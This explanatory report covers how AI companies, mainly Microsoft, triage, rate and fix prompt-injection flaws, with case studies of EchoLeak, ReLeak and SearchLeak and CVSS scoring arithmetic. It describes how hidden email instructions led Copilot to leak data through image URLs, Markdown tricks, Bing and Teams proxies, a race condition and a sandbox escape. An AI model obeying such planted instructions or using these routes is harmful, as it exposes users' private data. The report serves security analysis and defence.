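# How AI companies respond to reported prompt-injection flaws, and how severity ratings affect whether they are fixed

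## How prompt-injection flaws are reported, rated and fixed

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows the text as an instruction instead of treating it as data. AI assistants now read their users' email, documents and web pages, and some can send messages or run commands, so an attacker's text can make them leak a password or delete a file.

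Security researchers report these flaws, usually privately, to the company that makes the product. Companies fix some of them within days. They respond to others by adding a warning to the documentation, and close others without changing anything, arguing that the attacker had to trick the user or that the product worked as designed. The response seems to depend largely on the report's severity rating, which often depends on whether the victim had to click something.

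### One stream of text

A developer who builds an email assistant writes standing instructions for the model. When a user types a request, the software adds whatever text the request calls for, such as that morning's emails. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates the developer's instructions from a stranger's email.

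In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model can't separate them in this way because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a similar fix. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection. The company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022, before it had that name and four months before it became public, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining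 prompt injection*. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of the firm Pillar Security still described the problem as unresolved, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant, whereas in indirect prompt injection the attacker leaves the text in something the assistant will later read for someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems.

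The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters as soon as somebody files a report, because an indirect injection works against somebody else, while a direct one often has no victim. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that the company refuses reports of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, partly because they mostly affect the session of the person who typed them and are hard to tell apart.

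### What a damaging attack needs

Suppose a landlord uses an assistant that can search her mailbox and show images in its answers. A stranger emails her an enquiry about a flat and hides instructions for the assistant below the visible message, in white text on a white background. The instructions are to look up the landlord's bank details and add an image to its answer, with those details in the image's web address. The next morning, she asks the assistant to summarise her new mail. It reads the enquiry, finds her bank details in an older message and includes the image in its summary. Her browser automatically requests the image from the stranger's server, and the request contains her account number, but she sees only the summary and perhaps a broken image.

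This attack needed text from outside (the enquiry), access to private data (the mailbox) and a way to send that data out (the image request). Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users never to give one assistant all three. Removing any one of them would have prevented the attack from leaking the landlord's bank details.

The exfiltration channel, the route by which stolen data reaches the attacker, differs between products. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, lists images that the browser fetches automatically, links that the user has to click, and tools that let the assistant publish data directly. It also lists a covert one-bit signal, which the attacker reads from whether the assistant used a tool.

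Private access can also mean the ability to take actions, instead of access to secret data. An assistant that can run commands may delete files on a stranger's orders without any data leaving the system. The three-part test is therefore a good guide to data theft but a weaker one to other harm. Fogel makes a similar reservation in Poireault's report, saying that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the parts.

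### How much the victim has to do

The landlord did nothing careless. Other attacks ask less of their victims, or more.

Some attacks need no action from the victim. The assistant sorts or labels incoming mail automatically, and the stranger's paragraph takes effect while the landlord is asleep. In others, like the example above, the victim asks for an ordinary task and the assistant reads the planted text while doing it. Researchers tend to call both kinds "zero-click", which can mislead, because the term means only that the victim does nothing beyond normal use of the product, and they may still have to use it. For example, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the firm Aim Security made public in June 2025, is called zero-click, yet the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes a victim who "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot".

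EchoLeak also shows how small the difference between a one-click and a zero-click attack can be. In one version, the attack put a link in Copilot's answer, and no data left until the victim clicked it. Replacing the link with an image removed that step because browsers load images automatically, though Aim's researchers then had to bypass a block on images from unknown servers. The planted email and the stolen data could be the same in both versions.

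A one-click attack can also work without a planted email. Some assistants accept pre-filled links, web addresses that open the assistant with a prompt already written in it. If the attacker sends the landlord such a link and she clicks it, the genuine assistant opens under her account and submits the attacker's prompt automatically. The assistant receives the prompt as if she had written it, so a defence that marks outside content as untrusted does not mark it. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reported that a single crafted link could make the assistant of Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, send out company data. Atlassian has fixed the flaw.

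Other products put the attacker's text in the input box but don't submit it, so the victim has to click and then press Enter with the text visible on the screen. The attacks that require the most from the victim need her to approve an action, such as sending an email or running a command, before the assistant takes it. Microsoft relies on user approval in Outlook, where Copilot can draft a message but the user must send it, and its guidance for developers describes checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defence.

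Version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that scores a flaw from 0 to 10, has three categories of user interaction. *User Interaction*, a reference page from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines them as none, passive (limited and involuntary) and active (specific, conscious acts). A user's request for a summary looks passive under these definitions. Yet Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database, using the older version 3.1, both recorded EchoLeak as needing no user interaction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that their scores still differed, with Microsoft giving 9.3 and the database 7.5.

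Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems, the table that maps types of flaw to severity ratings, has two categories for injections that steal data or misuse a victim's powers. One covers attacks that need no user interaction, and the other, rated one grade lower, covers attacks that need "one or more clicks". A link that submits its prompt automatically therefore falls in the same category as one that waits for the victim to press Enter, although only the second gives the victim a chance to read the prompt and stop. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

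### From submission to publication

A researcher with a working attack first looks for the vendor's disclosure policy, which is its published rules for receiving reports. Plain disclosure programmes can offer recognition and some protection from prosecution, and bug bounties also pay (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). Many vendors take reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose staff may check a report before the vendor does.

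The vendor then makes a first assessment of the report, called triage. *HackerOne Process*, which the software company GitLab publishes for its security staff, shows roughly how this works. Staff review the platform's check of the report, using a separate test environment to reproduce attacks, and decide whether the report is out of scope, a duplicate, merely informative or a description of a feature. They calculate a CVSS score, set a severity and assign a due date only for the remaining reports.

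That order limits how much a severity rating can explain, because a vendor that closes a report as expected behaviour may never rate it. One example is *prompt leaking*, an attack that makes an application reveal its hidden instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) says that all six vendors who were sent reports of the attack acknowledged them, but only Alibaba and Baidu assigned a severity, which was medium. Microsoft's bug bar lists the extraction of hidden instructions as out of scope.

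Reproducing an injection is also less clear-cut than reproducing an ordinary bug, since a model may follow the planted text on one run and ignore it on the next. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, accepts an injection by a third party only if the resulting behaviour occurs at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

A report's rating decides its place in the queue. Microsoft states that for online services it always prioritises issues of important and critical severity, its top two grades. Consistent bias in the ratings therefore does more harm than scattered errors, because it reorders the queue. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) makes this point about automated triage. It tested eight language models on 240 bounty reports and found that their rating errors followed a pattern.

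The assessed impact of a flaw also affects how much the reporter is paid, so disputes over impact are often about money. Google's programme for AI flaws pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data, SecurityWeek reported.

EchoLeak went through the remaining stages in the usual order. Aim reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory with a CVE, the public identifier for a specific vulnerability, and Aim published its research the same day. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the details come out after the fix or after a deadline the researcher has announced. Taking about four months to fix a flaw is ordinary. *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative,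 which gives software vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report is published by default within 30 days of either side requesting disclosure, unless one of them objects. This default covers only reports in the "resolved" state, so if the vendor turned a report down, the researcher's own blog may be the only record.

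### How a report can end

Vendors use many labels for the end of a case. Seven outcomes cover most of them.

| Outcome | Meaning | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The vendor has removed the flaw, and the reported attack no longer works | Changed |
| Partly mitigated | The vendor has blocked a step or lowered the odds, but some version of the attack still works | Changed in part |
| Documented only | The vendor warns users about the behaviour and leaves it in place | None |
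| Duplicate or already known | Another researcher or the vendor's own staff found the flaw first | Depends on the earlier report |
| Not applicable | The report shows no reproducible flaw or no harm to security | None |
| Out of scope | The vendor's policy excludes this type of flaw or this product | Usually none |
| Will not fix | The vendor agrees that the behaviour exists and accepts the risk | None |

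The platforms' labels blur some of these distinctions. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, "informative" covers out-of-scope reports and known issues, and often implies that the company has accepted a risk. Reports also get this label automatically if a request for more information stays open for more than 30 days. Bugcrowd's *Understanding substates* lists an "informational" report as both valid and rejected. Bugcrowd used to call this outcome "won't fix". Its *The Informational Revolution* says it dropped that label because it implied that the customer was refusing to repair something broken, when the feature might be working as intended. Some customers were concerned about that implication for legal reasons. The new label avoids it, but outsiders can't tell from the label whether a report describes an accepted risk or a non-issue.

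The label also affects researchers. HackerOne adds seven points to a researcher's reputation for a report marked resolved, adds none for one marked informative, and subtracts five for one marked not applicable.

### Three kinds of repair

The quickest fix in the landlord example is a filter that recognises the hidden paragraph's wording. It stops that email, and the researcher's demonstration fails on the retest, but a paraphrase may still get through. David C warns against filtering for known phrases because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. EchoLeak's email got past a Microsoft classifier because it read like a normal request to a human colleague.

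The vendor can also retrain the model to give outside text less authority. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed one such scheme, the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to rank the developer's rules above the user's requests and both above text from third parties. This training can work against attack wordings that nobody has listed, but it only makes injections less likely to succeed, because the ranking is, in Rijo's words, "a preference, not a partition." In 2026, indirect injections still succeeded between 42% and 68% of the time in StakeBench, a test of two web agents that Rijo describes.

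The third repair closes the exfiltration channel, or withdraws the permission that the attack depends on, without changing the model. If the assistant cannot load images from unknown servers, the image trick fails however the stranger words the email. Microsoft calls such defences deterministic, and calls filters and training probabilistic. It used a deterministic defence when the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, and later blocked certain untrusted links as well. Google's Gemini also does not display images from external addresses, according to a Google document quoted by Checkmarx, which sells security products. Willison, who has collected dozens of these attacks, wrote in June 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by this method.

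Each flaw that prompt injection can exploit needs its own fix. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, the bug bounty hunter Thacker describes an email assistant with three such flaws: it displays images from any server, it can send mail, and it can fetch web pages. Allowing images only from trusted servers stops the image leak but does nothing about outgoing mail, which needs the user's approval. Thacker complains that programme managers see "prompt injection" in two such reports and close one as a duplicate of the other. If they do, one flaw can remain unfixed after the vendor has marked the report as fixed.

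Closing a channel also leaves the injection itself working. The stranger's paragraph can still steer the landlord's summary, though it can no longer send her bank details out through an image. That is consistent with Microsoft's position that an injection counts as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact. But some products have no channel to close. Thacker's example is an assistant that reads security logs and raises alarms. An attacker who can write into the logs can tell it to ignore a break-in, so no alarm is raised. Unless a person reviews every alert, which would defeat the purpose of the product, the vendor can rely only on filters, instructions and training.

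## Microsoft's severity table and the zero-click Copilot leaks

Microsoft's bug bar for AI systems has three rows for prompt injection. The top two cover attacks that steal another user's data or take a privileged action on that user's behalf, which Microsoft rates as critical if they need no interaction and important if they need a click. The lowest row covers injections that only let the attacker influence or manipulate what the model writes. An attack that makes Thacker's log-reading assistant ignore a break-in would probably fall in this row, because it steals nothing and takes no action on anyone's behalf.

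The table's two rows for data theft apply regardless of what the attacker steals. A canteen menu and a merger plan both count as another user's data, so stealing either without the victim clicking anything is rated critical. But Microsoft treats the table as a guideline, so its staff have some leeway.

Microsoft does not treat prompt leaking, the extraction of an assistant's system prompt, as a vulnerability. It does treat extracting what another user typed as one, and rates it important if the text was confidential. Microsoft decides whether reports that a model produced hateful or dangerous content are in scope, but does not rate their severity.

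### The 2023 version

Microsoft introduced the table in August 2023 and called the attack "command injection". Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that it chose this name because the ability to add text to a prompt was a flaw only if the text substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Adding irrelevant information would not count. The name also allowed for commands that arrive in images.

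In that announcement, severity depended on who the attack affected. If only the attacker saw the manipulated answer, the report was out of scope. Microsoft assigned a higher severity if other users saw the answer, or if the answer fed into decisions that affected them. The announcement did not mention clicks. It listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, with severity depending on how confidential the prompt was.

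The current version is easier to apply because a researcher can usually tell whether an attack needs a click, whereas two people could easily disagree about what counts as a substantial change in behaviour. However, some harms now seem to be rated lower. In 2023, a false all-clear from the log-reading assistant would have counted as an answer that affects decisions about other people, which was a reason for a higher severity. It now appears to count only as influence over output.

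### The same click in Windows

Microsoft's separate bug bar for Windows treats clicks quite differently. It classes clicking a link in an email as a normal, simple action that does not lower a rating. Only "extensive" interaction can do that, such as typing a web address by hand or clicking through a warning. A flaw can still be critical if it lets an attacker run code on a victim's computer after the victim clicks a link in an email. Microsoft makes an exception for extensive interaction because it slows an attack down, and the company wants its top rating to identify attacks that spread fast.

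The AI table is more lenient than the Windows table towards one-click attacks that take actions, but not towards those that steal data. An injection that makes an assistant perform a privileged action after one click is rated important, while a Windows flaw that runs code after one click can be critical. The Windows table rates information disclosure no higher than important, whether or not the victim clicks, so one-click data theft gets the same rating under both tables and zero-click data theft gets a higher one under the AI table.

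Copilot also falls under Microsoft's table for online services, which grades most flaws by the sensitivity of the data they expose. Microsoft puts payment data and customer data in the most sensitive class. The table rates a missing access check that exposes another customer's sensitive data as critical, whether or not the victim has to click anything. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in a web page, the table makes a distinction like the one for AI, and its critical example requires no action by the victim.

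Microsoft wrote in 2023 that its older categories also apply automatically to AI systems. A researcher who reports a one-click leak of payment data could therefore argue that the flaw should be rated critical under the online-services table instead of important under the AI table. Microsoft might not accept this argument, since the AI table has a row that describes the attack exactly.

### What a rating leads to

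Microsoft's published servicing criteria, which set out when a flaw gets a security update, are for Windows and do not cover an assistant that runs on Microsoft's own servers. The nearest equivalent for online services is Microsoft's promise to prioritise every important and critical issue, but it sets no deadline. Microsoft makes no such promise about moderate and low-severity issues.

Both rows for theft in the AI table are above that line, so on paper a Copilot data leak that requires a click is still a priority for a fix. The click can affect where the report ranks among other priorities, and it more clearly affects whether the public hears of the flaw and how much the researcher earns.

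The public may not hear about a flaw in a cloud service because the fix is invisible to users. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains that the company's cloud fixes reach every user at once and usually require nothing from them. Cloud companies did not use to disclose such flaws unless customers had to act. In June 2024 Microsoft said it would start issuing CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install. Its *Toward greater transparency* (2024) links the change to new CVE programme rules, which encourage companies to publish a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to act on it.

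Three Copilot flaws illustrate the policy. Microsoft rated them critical, fixed them entirely in the cloud and published them on 7 May 2026, according to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026).

The 2024 commitment does not cover flaws rated important, but Microsoft can still publish them and sometimes has a practical reason to. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) describes an important-rated flaw that required user interaction and affected Copilot's Android and iOS apps. Microsoft released security updates for it. If a one-click flaw exists only on Microsoft's servers, the policy lets the company fix it without issuing a CVE. The researcher's account might then be the only public record of the flaw.

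Severity's effect on payment is easier to measure. In October 2023, Microsoft announced its first bounty for AI flaws, which covered Bing's AI features and paid up to $15,000 (Microsoft, 2023). In February 2025, it began paying up to $5,000 for moderate flaws in its consumer Copilot products because, according to Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025), even moderate flaws can have significant implications for security. Low-severity issues typically earn nothing.

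Microsoft's clearest list of rewards is in its bounty programme for Dynamics and Power Platform, its business applications. The programme offers $30,000 for a critical flaw of the type that includes prompt injection, $20,000 for an important one, and nothing for a moderate or low one. If needing a click lowers a flaw's rating from critical to important, the researcher receives $10,000 less. An incomplete report earns only a tenth of the full amount. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces, had its own bounty of $250 to $30,000, but only from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and only for participants in an event.

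Microsoft typically pays no bounty for flaws that are already public or known to the company, or for injections that affect only the attacker. A broader exclusion covers any pattern for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Read strictly, this could exclude nearly all prompt injections, since they share the same underlying cause and Microsoft is working on general defences against it. Microsoft evidently doesn't read it that way, because it listed prompt injection among the categories that earned a bonus at a live hacking event, provided the flaw was important or critical.

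### EchoLeak, from email to leaked data

EchoLeak is the best-known flaw in the critical row. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the company's emails, files and Teams conversations and adds what it finds to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, EchoLeak was able to exploit this method because a search of the employee's mailbox also covers email from strangers.

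The attack began with an email sent to an employee from outside the company, worded to get past Microsoft's injection classifier. It took effect only when the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email along with internal documents, which put the attacker's instructions and the company's secrets in the same prompt. Aim Security called this an "LLM scope violation", its term for a model leaking information beyond the context where it belongs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

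Copilot still had to send the data out, so the instructions told it to put the sensitive information in a web address in its answer. In Willison's (2025) summary of the attack, this was the address of a link, while the zero-click version used the address of an image.

As a defence against such links, Copilot normally removed outside addresses from its answers. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got around this with a less common notation for links in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses. The same method worked for images. Images from unknown servers were blocked, but the attacker could send the data through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch outside addresses on request.

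EchoLeak worked only if the classifier missed the email, the link filter missed the address and the approved list included a server that forwarded requests. The attack was complicated to devise, but once it existed, an attacker only had to send an email.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025. In its June advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft said it had issued the CVE only for transparency and referred readers to the 2024 policy on critical cloud flaws. The advisory recorded no exploitation.

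The description in the CVE record still used the vocabulary of 2023, "Ai command injection", as Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows.

### Why a question to Copilot was not a click

Microsoft's score of 9.3 for EchoLeak assumed no user interaction. This is debatable, since the attack could not work until the employee asked Copilot something. Press accounts at the time hedged. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* put "almost" in brackets before "any user interaction", and Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) described an attack that "bypasses most user action".

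The attack can be called zero-click because the attacker didn't have to persuade the employee to do anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes it as working "without relying on specific user behavior". People who have Copilot would ask it questions anyway. Advice to beware of suspicious links would not have helped, because in the image version there was no link to avoid and the employee did not need to open the email.

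However, the label doesn't reflect the role of chance. The attack could work only if Copilot retrieved the attacker's email in response to a question the employee asked.

If Microsoft had counted the employee's question as an interaction, its AI severity table would have rated EchoLeak "important". The flaw would still have had priority for a fix, but the 2024 policy would not have committed Microsoft to issuing a CVE, and customers had nothing to install that might have alerted them to the flaw.

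### ReLeak

The team that found EchoLeak joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented as a sequel. As with EchoLeak, each attack began with an email containing hidden instructions, which stayed unopened in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it for an ordinary request from the employee. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the three attacks differed in the way the data left.

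| How the data left | CVE | Date of fix in 2026 | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot put the data in an image's address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on when it fetched the image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | 87 to 109 days |
| Copilot saved a document with the data in a link, and Microsoft's background processing sent it out | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | 83 to 105 days |
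| Copilot ran code that sent the data straight to the attacker's server | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 28 to 50 days |

The times are ranges because Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft made all the repairs on its own servers.

In the document attack, the strangest of the three, the data was stolen after the conversation had ended, so closing Copilot as soon as the answer looked odd would not have stopped it. Copilot could create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file and save it to the company's storage. Microsoft's servers then processed the new file automatically and sent the data out. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that this took between one and eight minutes in Cato's tests and that nobody had to open the file.

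The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from other systems. Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox, but Cato's researchers got around this restriction. This is some evidence against the view that closing a channel is more reliable than training or filtering the model, because a block on network traffic is a deterministic defence. But engineers know how to repair this kind of failure, and Microsoft could restore the promised restriction without having to solve prompt injection.

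Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6. That score is "high" on CVSS's own scale, so the critical rating must come from Microsoft's assessment. The score was originally 7.4, and Antipov gives no reason for the increase. Microsoft may have changed the entry for user interaction from "required" to "none", which can raise a data leak's score from exactly 7.4 to 8.6. If so, Microsoft first counted the employee's request to Copilot as user interaction and later stopped doing so.

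The ratings of the other two flaws were not public in early December because their CVE records were only reserved. Both qualify as critical under the AI table, since they let an attacker steal another user's data without a click. Yet Microsoft took about eight weeks longer to fix them than to fix the sandbox. If all three had the same rating, something else must explain the gap, possibly the type of repair. Bing's image fetching and the processing of stored files presumably serve other features, so Microsoft may have had to change them more carefully.

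Microsoft still fixed all three flaws somewhat faster than EchoLeak, which took about four months. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knew of no real attacks using the flaws.

Cato concluded that in the year since EchoLeak "too little progress has been made". The company sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The CVE numbers and Microsoft's repairs support a narrower one. Microsoft had closed the route EchoLeak used to get data out, but Copilot could still follow instructions in an email, and features such as file creation and the code interpreter offered other routes. Cato's researchers found these with help from AI agents, which they directed to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. With such agents, searching for the next open route probably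 takes less human effort than it did in 2025.

Antipov notes that SearchLeak, an earlier attack on Copilot, used a route similar to the Bing one, but the victim had to click at least once.

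## A one-click Copilot flaw that received three severity ratings

SearchLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal an employee's emails and files if the employee clicked one link. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 4 June 2026 as CVE-2026-42824. It rated the flaw critical, its top grade, but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. Four days later the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which is high. The database's score was higher only because it didn't account for the employee having to click the link.

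### From a link to the attacker's server

Varonis, which sells data-security products, found SearchLeak in Copilot's Enterprise Search, a tool for searching a company's emails, meetings and files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the attack combined three weaknesses. Microsoft's official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), confirms an injection flaw that could leak information and required user interaction. It does not describe how the attack worked, so those details come from Varonis alone.

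The web address of the search page could contain a search query, which Copilot treated as a prompt, following any instructions in it. An attacker could write a link that told Copilot to find a recent email and copy its subject line into the address of an image. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt with the employee's access rights. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com page, so a filter that checks whether a site is trustworthy was unlikely to block it.

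The attacker then needed the employee's browser to load the image. To prevent this, Microsoft's software wrapped each finished Copilot answer in a code block, which makes a browser display any HTML as plain text. But Copilot's answers appear piece by piece, and the browser processed each piece as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the software wrapped the answer. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

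The search page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a browser may load content. The list included Bing but not the attacker's server, so the browser would not load an image directly from the attacker. Bing has a feature that searches for pictures similar to one at a given address, and Bing's own servers fetch that picture. The attacker could have the browser send Bing an address on the attacker's server, with the stolen subject line in it. Because the policy did not apply to Bing's servers, they would then fetch the address and deliver the subject line to the attacker. EchoLeak had used a Microsoft Teams service in much the same way.

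Taler demonstrated how to steal an email's subject line, which can be valuable because it may contain a login code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes often stay valid for several minutes. Taler says an attacker could also have taken information such as meeting notes, salaries and acquisition plans.

The race condition and the Bing weakness are types of flaw that web developers have known about for years. Taler argues that the injection made them usable here and that the attack needed all three weaknesses, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing any one. Microsoft has not said which it fixed. It evidently did not close every route through Bing, because Cato Networks reported another that summer as part of ReLeak.

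Taler gives no date for Varonis's report to Microsoft. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April, so the company probably knew of the flaw by then. By 4 June it had fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. Details of how the attack worked became public on 15 June, when the press reported Varonis's research.

### How a click costs one point

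CVSS 3.1 calculates its base score from eight properties of a flaw, called metrics. Microsoft and the database each published the values they chose for these metrics in a shorthand called a vector. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) includes both vectors, which differ only on whether the attack needs user interaction. Microsoft chose "required" (UI:R), and the database chose "none" (UI:N).

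| Metric | Value for SearchLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required (Microsoft) or none (database) | 0.62 or 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged | Decides which formula applies |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | None | 0 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

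The last three metrics measure the harm. SearchLeak exposed data but did not alter it or put any system out of service, so only confidentiality counts:

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

The first four metrics measure how easy the attack is:

Exploitability with no user interaction = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Exploitability with user interaction = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

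When the scope is unchanged, the base score is the sum of impact and exploitability. That gives 7.48 without the click and 6.43 with it. CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, so the scores become 7.5 and 6.5.

The click therefore lowers the score by about 1.05 points, and it would do the same for a more harmful attack that was equally easy to carry out. This was enough to change SearchLeak's label, because CVSS rates scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium and from 7.0 to 8.9 as high. Version 3.1 rates user interaction only as "none" or "required", so clicking one link to a real Microsoft page lowers the score as much as clicking through a series of security warnings.

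The scope metric, which records whether the harm extends beyond the component that has the flaw, could have changed the score nearly as much. If Microsoft had set scope to "changed", SearchLeak would have scored 7.4 even with the click counted.

Assessors also disagree about scope more often than about user interaction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the vulnerability database, compares its assessments with those of software companies. Its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026) lists 40 flaws that NIST and Microsoft assessed differently. They disagreed about scope in 23 cases and about user interaction in eight.

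### Why the database counted no click

For SearchLeak, NIST gave its reason as "User Interaction not identified", which does not mean that its analysts found a way to carry out the attack without a click. They added their assessment on 8 June, a week before Varonis's research became public. Microsoft's one-sentence description of the flaw mentioned an attacker disclosing information over a network, but not a link. The database had also received Microsoft's vector, which marked user interaction as required, but the analysts apparently did not accept that without a supporting description.

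NIST gave the same reason for five other Microsoft flaws on its list. Two of them match SearchLeak in every other metric, so Microsoft would also have scored them 6.5 and the database 7.5. In two other cases, NIST did the opposite and recorded user interaction where Microsoft had recorded none.

Taler's account shows that Microsoft's 6.5 is the correct result of the formula, because the attack needed a click. NIST's database still listed 7.5 on 18 June, three days after the details came out. It had also given 7.5 to EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that needed no click, so its scores did not reflect that difference.

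Some press reports confused the ratings further. The Next Web wrongly wrote that the database agreed with Microsoft's 6.5 and that the 7.5 was another outlet's mistake. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explained the two scores accurately but attributed Microsoft's "critical" rating to Varonis. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026) reported all three ratings correctly.

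TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* stated that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical". Neither Microsoft nor the database gave it a 10. The error may come from Taler's statement that Microsoft gave the flaw a "max severity rating of critical", which is easy to mistake for a maximum score. CVSS also labels scores from 9.0 to 10 "critical", but Microsoft's "critical" rating is separate and has no numerical score.

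### Why Microsoft rated it critical

Microsoft's AI bug bar rates an injection that steals data after a click as important, one grade below critical. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical in an advisory that also recorded the need for user interaction, so it did not overlook the click. It has not explained the higher rating.

Besides SearchLeak, Microsoft gave its top grade to two other Copilot flaws, CoSnitch and CVE-2026-24299. CoSnitch also needed a click. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) reports that the other flaw required user interaction and scored only 5.3. That is lower than SearchLeak's score because Microsoft judged the attack harder to carry out. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the finder's own account, describes a chain of flaws that could steal data and plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. CVE-2026-24299 is weaker evidence that flaws needing a click can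 get the top grade, since the interaction may have been an ordinary request to Copilot.

Microsoft's severity ratings do not follow CVSS scores. Action1's *CVE-2026-26133* describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that scored 7.1 and that Microsoft rated important. Microsoft rated CVE-2026-24299 critical, though it scored only 5.3.

Microsoft may have applied its table for online services, which can rate such a leak critical even though the attack requires a click. SearchLeak fits that table fairly well, since it combined an injection with two conventional web flaws and could expose login codes. Or Microsoft's staff may have used the leeway in its AI table. The company's advisory does not show which explanation is correct.

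The public record is also a biased sample, because Microsoft promises to publish cloud flaws rated critical but not those rated important. It may have fixed other one-click flaws without publishing an advisory. The published cases show that a flaw can be rated critical even if it requires a click, but not how often the click lowers the rating.

SearchLeak's lower CVSS score probably had little practical effect. Companies often use these scores to decide which updates to install first, and there was no update to install for SearchLeak.

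### Reprompt

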